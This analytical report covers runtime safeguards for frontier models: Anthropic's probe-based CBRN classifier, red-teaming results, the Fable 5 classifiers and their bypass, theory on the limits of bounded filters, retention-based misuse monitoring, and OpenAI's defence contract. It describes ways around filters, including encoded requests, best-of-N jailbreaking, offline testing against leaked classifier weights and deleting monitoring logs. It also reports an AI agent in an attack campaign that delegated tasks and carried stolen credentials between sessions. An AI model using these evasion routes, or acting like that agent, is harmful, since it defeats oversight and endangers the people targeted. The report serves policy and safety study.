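Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that assesses each answer together with its request. This worked better but cost 50% more. To save money, they added a cheap first check, and the expensive classifier runs only on exchanges that this check flags as suspicious. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm triggers the expensive classifier rather than a refusal.

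In the final design, the cheap check is a linear probe. As the model processes each token, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher z means harm is more likely. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

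Training the probe is harder than running it. Two conversations can open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them turn to weapons. Since each training conversation has a single label, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the shared opening as harmless in the second case. Cunningham and colleagues first average z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the error at each position t by:

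exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the conversation. Positions with a high score count most, and those with a low score hardly count. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at little cost, while a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange. The software combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. For example, with invented numbers, a student's question that scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier would total −0.7, and the answer would continue if the cut-off were 0. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

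Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. They compared it with three other designs, including their own rebuild of the earlier version:

| Design | Added computing cost (rebuilt earlier version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
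|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (rebuilt earlier version) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's 3.5% is a share of the earlier version's overhead, not of the total compute used to run the model. If the earlier version added 23.7%, the new one would add 0.035 × 23.7%, or about 0.8%. The conversion is rough because the rebuilt version used different classifiers from those in the 2025 estimate, but Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1% extra compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less compute to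 run.

Anthropic also describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop from the rebuilt version's 0.073% is only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final system's big improvement over the rebuilt version was its lower cost.

### How far to trust the red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions and could earn up to $35,000. A language model graded the answers against a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model on more than five of the eight questions. The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of any they tested, and nobody found an attack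 that worked on all eight questions.

One vulnerability is a small number to base a rate on. At the rebuilt version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The programme also changed between tests, with new rewards and four new questions. The new design is probably stronger, but these counts don't show by how much.

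Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks that determined experts find. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but specialists outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic reports that a bounty on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak. Grading can also overstate an attack's success. In the 2025 tests, many of the best-scoring reports described attacks that reworded the question into something innocuous or drew very long answers that happened to include enough of the key points.

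### Later versions: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with additional classifiers. These classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on building frontier AI models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when a classifier flags a request, the service passes it to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch.

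The new rules affected many more people than the CBRN filter had. Anthropic expected the switch to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to CMOtech UK. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the new rules are far broader. Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch and accepted that this would turn away many legitimate users. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. These changes cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

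Amazon researchers bypassed the cybersecurity filter and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the bypass may have mattered less than the reaction suggests.

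For Fable 5.1, which is more capable at cybersecurity than its predecessor, Fable 5, Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block a wider margin of probably harmless requests. It still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though less serious ones may exist.

### What the filter needs from the runtime

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much can depend on the software around a model, because a customer who had Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's. To work as Anthropic intends, the filters need access to activations, the ability to interrupt an answer, fast updates, account histories and some secrecy.

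A deployer with the weights could still read the activations and run the probe with almost no extra compute. But even an honest deployer might accidentally weaken the probe by fine-tuning the model, because that changes the activations the probe's weights were fitted to. A filtering company that sees only text cannot use a probe.

Interrupting an answer requires control of the software that delivers it, and a deployer who runs the model has that control. The 128-token bug showed that a small fault in this software can undo a good classifier, and a deployer could do the same on purpose by ignoring the stop signal. The same control lets a developer alter answers without telling anyone. Fable 5's restrictions on frontier AI development originally lowered the quality of its help invisibly. Anthropic apologised after the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", according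 to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), and it now openly sends flagged requests to another model.

Anthropic's June repair worked because every user's requests passed through filters the company could replace. With a downloaded model, the deployer would decide whether to install the new classifier.

Account histories help because attackers usually need many tries. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That threshold is about 100 times the final system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic, so a developer could look for customer accounts with similarly high refusal rates. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards, as far as each platform's retention rules allow. A developer can do none of this when the requests never leave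 the deployer's machines.

How much secrecy matters is less clear. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the 2025 prototype was built, and it still held up, so hiding the general design does not seem essential. Keeping the classifier's weights secret matters more, because anyone who has them can test attacks on the filter offline, see the score for each attempt, and find one that works before using the real service. A hostile deployer has no need to do this, because it can remove the filter. The risk falls on honest deployers who use a downloadable guard model, since their users can download the same one.

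### Why a smaller filter may miss things

Even on Anthropic's own servers, cost limits how much computing a filter can use. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that filters with limited computing cannot be relied on to remove all harmful output. They build on Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), who used cryptography to show that harmful and harmless cases can look identical to an efficient outside filter, while a more powerful model with access to hidden information can tell them apart.

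If a request is written in a code that the model has enough computing power to break but the filter does not, the filter cannot tell a coded request for a poem from a coded request for a nerve agent, so it can only let both through or block both.

Dutt and colleagues assume that the original model has some chance of giving a harmful answer, and that refusal training makes such answers less likely without making any of them impossible. They then add a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per request.

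Their main cryptographic theorem compares that filter with an ideal one that removes every harmful answer and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse) exist, then for some models, any efficient filter without access to the model's internals differs from the ideal by at least a fixed amount. The proof makes harmfulness depend on a secret key, so a filter that could spot the harmful answers without the key could also break the encryption.

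A separate theorem covers filters that learn only from statistical summaries of the model's behaviour. In the worst case, the remaining share of harmful answers is at least proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of what counts as harmful and m is the number of queries. The paper gives proof sketches for both results.

Some of these assumptions are safe. Most of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, and standard language models give every possible token a probability above zero unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. But that probability can be far too small to matter, and the assumption doesn't specify its size.

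Others fit real filters less well. The cryptographic theorem proves that hard cases exist, but not that requests for weapons are usually among them. A real attacker also has to get the disguised request past the filter, have the model understand it, and be able to read the answer. The drop in Claude Opus 4's science score shows that disguise can make the model perform worse. The theorem also covers only filters without access to the results of the model's computation, and the probe has that access. However, nobody has proved that a probe will always find the harmful meaning in those results.

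Dutt and colleagues also state more broadly that every limited filter leaves some minimum rate of harmful answers. This result assumes that the filter must choose one of the model's answers. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a request are harmful, and a filter with perfect judgement picks from four of them. All four will be harmful 0.4⁴ of the time, or about 2.6%, leaving the filter nothing safe to pick. Anthropic's filters can refuse instead. A filter that refused everything would let through no harmful answers, so for real filters the result is better read to mean that they cannot block all harm while letting all harmless requests through.

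The paper's experiments add little evidence about filters like Anthropic's. Dutt and colleagues tested simple rules, based largely on keywords, and also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. With one such filter, a 120-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The rate was still falling at 64 queries, but a keyword filter would miss carefully worded harmful answers however many queries it made.

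A developer can narrow the gap in computing power between a model and its filter by using a larger filter. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate, and they built their prototype's classifiers from the same model the classifiers guarded. Anthropic chose smaller classifiers for the later systems, which kept costs down but left the model with more computing power than its filter.

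## Monitoring on another company's cloud: the 30-day retention rule for Claude

Catching someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests requires storing the requests and looking at them together. Anthropic made such storage a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 when it released them on 9 June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs stay in storage for 30 days on every platform that offers the models, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft's service for selling models on Azure).

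The rule changed little for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after replying. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, negotiated ZDR agreements no longer applied to traffic sent to the new models, and organisations could not opt out.

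The rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as substantially more capable than earlier models and riskier if misused. The list had two entries in June. By early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

### What Bedrock had promised

AWS designed Bedrock to keep its own staff from seeing customers' prompts and answers, an approach it calls "zero operator access". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that for every earlier Claude model, this data stayed inside AWS's systems and Anthropic never saw it. By default, Bedrock stored none of it after answering. These guarantees helped companies get Bedrock through legal and security reviews.

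They also limited what anyone could detect. AWS could still check each request as it passed through, but it had no text to compare with the customer's next request or with requests from other accounts. If researchers discovered a new kind of attack, nobody could search earlier traffic for it.

At launch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on Bedrock in only one data mode, called "provider_data_share". Customers who switched it on agreed that Anthropic would receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and possibly have people review them. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Bedrock customers had the models for three days before Anthropic withdrew them because of the US export controls.

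### What stored traffic adds

Anthropic gives several examples of misuse that only shows up across multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can involve many separate tasks that each look ordinary. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

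An invented calculation shows how much the history can matter. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is planning a cyberattack, and attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as legitimate security researchers do. A single request of that kind raises the chance that the customer is an attacker to about 1 in 50,000, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. If the requests are independent, which is a simplification, each further one doubles the odds:

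odds of an attacker after n requests = 2ⁿ / 99,999

After 10 requests the chance is about 1%, and after 20 it is about 91%. If a filter assesses each request separately, the chance it calculates never exceeds 1 in 50,000.

A provider could do this sum without storing any text by keeping a score for each request. Anthropic already does something similar by retaining its safety classifiers' results, even for customers with ZDR. A best-of-N attack that sets off hundreds of refusals should therefore leave a record even if no prompts are stored.

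Stored text helps more when every request scores as harmless, or when an attacker splits the work between accounts that can be linked only by their content. It also lets a reviewer clear a false alarm. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. Gogia sees the dispute as being about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals it keeps. Anthropic's examples make a good case for keeping some history, but they don't show how many attacks 30 days of full text would catch that stored scores would miss.

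### Who checks the traffic on each platform

All these services have filters that can block a single exchange, and some come from the cloud company. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes the safety filters that ship with Anthropic's models from Google's own classifier, which looks for child sexual abuse material and checks only the images in a request. AWS runs a similar check on Bedrock and may report what it finds to the authorities.

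The arrangements for stored traffic depend on where the customer buys the model. The table shows the default for Fable and omits the later exceptions for approved customers.

| Where the customer buys Fable | Who handles and analyses stored traffic | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic, or in an Anthropic-managed version on AWS or Google Cloud | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
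| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff |
| Google Cloud, in the Google-managed version | Google, with tools from both Google and Anthropic | Google staff; customers must also agree to share data with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |

The table's Bedrock entry follows AWS's more recent documentation, which also covers Fable 5.1. In June, AWS told customers that the data would leave its systems, while according to Anthropic's help page it would stay in AWS. A Bedrock customer's traffic now stays with AWS, as it did before June, but AWS keeps a copy for up to 30 days.

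The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's environment, but Google Cloud says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data within that environment. Google stores the logs in the region the customer chose, but customers can't encrypt them with their own keys.

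Retention rules for the same developer's models can also differ between clouds. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. Google logs all traffic to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for the same period, unless OpenAI approves an exemption. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, from its flagged-traffic rule. It doesn't give a reason, but retention would achieve less for a model that customers could download and run elsewhere.

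Google has a comparable rule for its own Gemini 4 version with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may keep logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review. For its other models, Google logs only suspicious prompts but can keep them for 90 days.

### Objections from customers and security specialists

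Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in standing between companies and model developers, and that without this separation a customer might as well buy from Anthropic. Farris also complained that AWS and Anthropic gave different answers about where the data would be, so customers could not promise their own clients that it would stay in a given region.

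The legal consequences didn't depend on the location. If Anthropic could read the traffic, it became a sub-processor, another company handling personal data on the customer's behalf. Customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of suppliers and reconsider their legal basis for each use. Farris also worried that American authorities could obtain European customers' prompts under the US CLOUD Act, which lets them demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

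InfoQ quotes a German Reddit user who called the rule a deal breaker, and another with health data whose privacy contract covered AWS but not Anthropic. These individual comments are weak evidence of how common the problem was. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

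Farris also complained about the launch. One setting turned on data sharing for a whole AWS account, and an employee with the right access could change it before the security team had heard of it. AWS published instructions for turning sharing on before it published guidance on blocking it. By 2 April, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, so the idea was at least two months old at launch. That makes the lack of warning harder to excuse, though it doesn't show when AWS learned of the decision.

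Anthropic defends the rule by saying it limits what happens to the data. It says it has never trained models on business customers' data without permission. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Customers who buy directly can also confine retention to one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, so a bank could use Fable for software testing and an older model for client files.

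These measures largely address the concern about curious employees. They do less to reduce the risk of keeping a copy at all, since hackers can steal it and a court can demand it. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never held their data. The 30-day limit also has exceptions, such as flagged conversations, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years.

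In an August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the 30-day retention rule. It said it could lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

### Moving the logs to the customer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns of misuse across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Both systems still keep a record, but it can be stored where the customer controls it.

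Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which Fable answers a request as usual, and the prompt and answer then go to the customer's own cloud account. The customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own key. Automated software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

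When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team can load it into the system it uses for other security alerts. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team then looks up the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and all the data stays in its environment.

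Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and lose some features, such as submitting large batches of requests for later processing and using Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

PSP follows much the same steps but differs in who receives the alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal.

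In the preview, the data could be stored either on infrastructure that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted under keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff do not. In its current documentation, OpenAI uses the name ZDR only for the first option and requires those customers to set up their own storage. Under the second, now called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its infrastructure and does not allow human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI can move a customer to this option for particular models after giving written notice. Under both options, and under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them.

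Even when a customer holds the encryption key, the provider's software has to decrypt the text to scan it, so the text is hidden from the provider's employees but not from its systems. When a customer manages its own key with Anthropic, each time Anthropic uses the key, the operation appears in the customer's cloud audit log. The log can reveal unexpected access, but it doesn't prove what the software did with the text afterwards. Gogia considers PSP entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. Hardware attestation, a signed statement about which code is running, could help with verification.

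Anthropic's new promise may also be incomplete. The company says that EFS needs no human review by its staff and that it keeps no copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. But its general data rules still let it keep flagged content for up to two years "even with ZDR", and they make no explicit exception for EFS. A cautious customer would want the contract to specify whether those rules apply to EFS.

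EFS entered public beta on 23 November 2026 for eligible organisations, on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Foundry support still to come. The June rule remains the default for everyone else, including smaller subscribers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported when Anthropic announced the change.

Anthropic gave eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 from September until EFS was ready, and on Bedrock this lasts until 31 December. For nearly three months, some of its largest customers could use these models without the stored record that Anthropic had described as necessary in June. Anthropic therefore did not treat the rule as indispensable for every customer, perhaps because it judged large, identifiable businesses to be a low risk or because it did not want to lose them.

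### If the customer is dishonest

Both systems suit a company that wants to catch the misuse. An employee may be using Claude to attack a competitor, a thief may have stolen the company's credentials, or an AI agent may have started breaking into databases without being asked. In each case the company's security team has good reason to investigate, and it knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal.

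If the company is behind the misuse, EFS sends the alert to the wrong people. The security team could tell Anthropic that the flagged activity was an authorised test of the company's defences. The team might also learn from the Safety Case which behaviour had attracted attention, and avoid repeating it.

A customer who owns the storage can also ordinarily delete files from it, and one who controls the encryption key can withdraw it. Either step could leave the monitoring software without the history it needs. The filters that block individual exchanges would still work, and because the customer doesn't control the running model, the provider could refuse further requests whenever its software cannot read the logs. The protection therefore depends on the provider noticing a gap in the logs and stopping the service in response.

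PSP would make it harder for a dishonest customer to hide an alert from OpenAI, which receives the category and severity directly. But a label such as "cyberattack, high severity" could apply to a criminal or to a security firm testing a client's network, and the customer decides which evidence to share.

OpenAI also has a power for such cases called Safety Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for particular models, keep the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing. This gives the customer a chance to object or stop using the model, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to move its work elsewhere, perhaps to an open-weight model. OpenAI would have no stored text from before the notice unless the customer provided it.

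Eligibility rules reduce the danger. A criminal who opens an account under a false name is unlikely to win approval for EFS or ZDR, so the ordinary retention rules would still apply. A thief who takes over an approved bank's account would come under the bank's arrangement, but the bank would want to catch the thief. The difficult case is an approved organisation whose own managers want the misuse, because Anthropic would then have only its blocking filters, its retained classifier results and whatever the organisation chose to report.

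## Contracts and cloud-only hosting: OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War

A developer can limit a customer's use of a model by contract. If it also runs the model, it can try to block forbidden uses as they happen. OpenAI says it does both in its agreement with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department has powers that a bank or hospital lacks. It interprets many of the laws the contract refers to, it can keep its work secret from most of the developer's staff, and it can shut a supplier out of military business.

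In July 2025, the Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes of military AI tools. In a January 2026 memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). That wording could cover refusals and filters as well as contract terms.

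### What OpenAI and the Department agreed

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February 2026 and published further wording on 2 March, after public criticism. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and then sets limits that correspond roughly to them:

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract terms | What the terms leave open |
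|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Results about Americans that a broader task produces incidentally |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Cases where no rule requires human control |
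| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |

The surveillance terms come from the March amendment. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), citing Axios, reported on 3 March that the parties had not yet signed the revision.

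OpenAI argues that its red lines are more enforceable than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's, because of how it supplies the model. The model runs only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). OpenAI runs and updates the model's safeguards, including classifiers, which it calls the "safety stack". Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. According to OpenAI, this arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.

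OpenAI also says that other developers have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. That looks doubtful in the case of Anthropic, which evidently had some technical control too. One of the Department's complaints was that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court opinion.

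If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department is using a developer-controlled runtime. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. The extracts don't show who administers the servers on the classified network, or whether the Department can demand changes to the safeguards.

### Why Anthropic refused similar terms

Anthropic asked for two exceptions to lawful use: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's contracts with the Department had never included either use. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential, but argued that current models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic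 offered to work with the Department to improve reliability, but the Department did not accept.

Amodei's objection to surveillance shows why Anthropic did not want to rely on the word "lawful". The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records, which may reveal little individually, into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that current law does not restrict this. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of a government using AI to search a huge store of messages and assign every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The cost of reading so many messages used to discourage such projects.

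*U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Department wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on US citizens, including location and web data, although it said it did not intend to use Claude for surveillance.

In the final week of talks, the Department offered terms that included some of Anthropic's own wording. *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic thought the Department could still set the restrictions aside when it considered that necessary. The source is anonymous, but the account fits Amodei's published argument. A limit that prohibits only what the law already prohibits places no further restriction on the customer.

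OpenAI's March amendment partly meets this objection, since it specifically mentions personal data bought from companies. But Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, sees two weaknesses in it. The sentence containing the ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could make the ban depend on how the Department reads those laws. The ban also covers only intentional surveillance, and the published text does not define surveillance. If an analyst studying a foreign network receives a list that includes hundreds of Americans, OpenAI and the Department could disagree about whether anyone broke the ban.

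OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Department cannot loosen the limits by changing its policy later. That would be a real protection if the full contract confirms it, but it would help less if the Department reinterpreted the same laws.

### The dispute over Anthropic's control

Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic promised to go to court in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), and said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any mission. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that Anthropic sought no part in operational decisions. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Department moved to other models.

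The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the narrower law. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. The Department may still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), but it may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

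On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its reasoning matters for any developer that wants to keep control of the runtime. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot keep using an old one forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

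OpenAI's safety stack might fit the same description, because a developer that can update classifiers and block requests can also deny the Department a function it wants. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Tillipman suggests that the Department accepted OpenAI's terms because they leave interpretation to the government and remove the risk that a supplier will disable the system during an operation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards. OpenAI and the Department may understand the agreement differently, and no public dispute has yet tested it.

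Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. The Department had already moved about 90% of the classified work to other models by 10 September, according to an estimate by Under Secretary Emil Michael quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

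### Can classifiers recognise a forbidden use?

Anthropic's weapons filters detect content that almost no customer should receive, whereas OpenAI's red lines concern what the Department does with an answer, which can depend on facts that aren't in the text. For example, an analyst might upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones were near three addresses on the same nights, either to find a foreign spy or to track American protesters. A classifier couldn't distinguish between these uses without information about whose phones they are, where the data came from and which legal authority covers the search. The analyst could also ask the model only to clean up the table, then match the phones with ordinary software.

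OpenAI's classifiers could still catch an obvious breach, such as a request to rank a city's residents by political loyalty. They could also look for warning signs, such as large numbers of American addresses, and pass those requests to a person. An invented example shows how much work this might create. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests break the surveillance rule, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It then flags 2,088 requests, and only about 4% of those are breaches:

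90 / (90 + 0.02 × 99,900) = 0.043

If the software blocked everything it flagged, it would interrupt nearly 2,000 lawful tasks. If OpenAI's cleared staff reviewed the requests instead, they would need to know enough about each operation to judge it. A security clearance does not give its holder access to every secret programme. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how much its staff can see, and it includes no test results for classifiers on this kind of work.

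The staff may also have little authority to object. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions". Altman hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate a safety stack that annoys it.

Refusal training has a similar problem, because some requests that a model should refuse from the public are routine for a military. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The Intercept also obtained contract documents describing special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

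OpenAI says it rejected that clause and that the document was a draft. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI says it does not supply "guardrails off" models. In the version for classified networks, the censors blacked out all the text under the same heading. These documents are good evidence that the Department wanted fewer refusals, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed.

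### Cloud-only hosting and weapons

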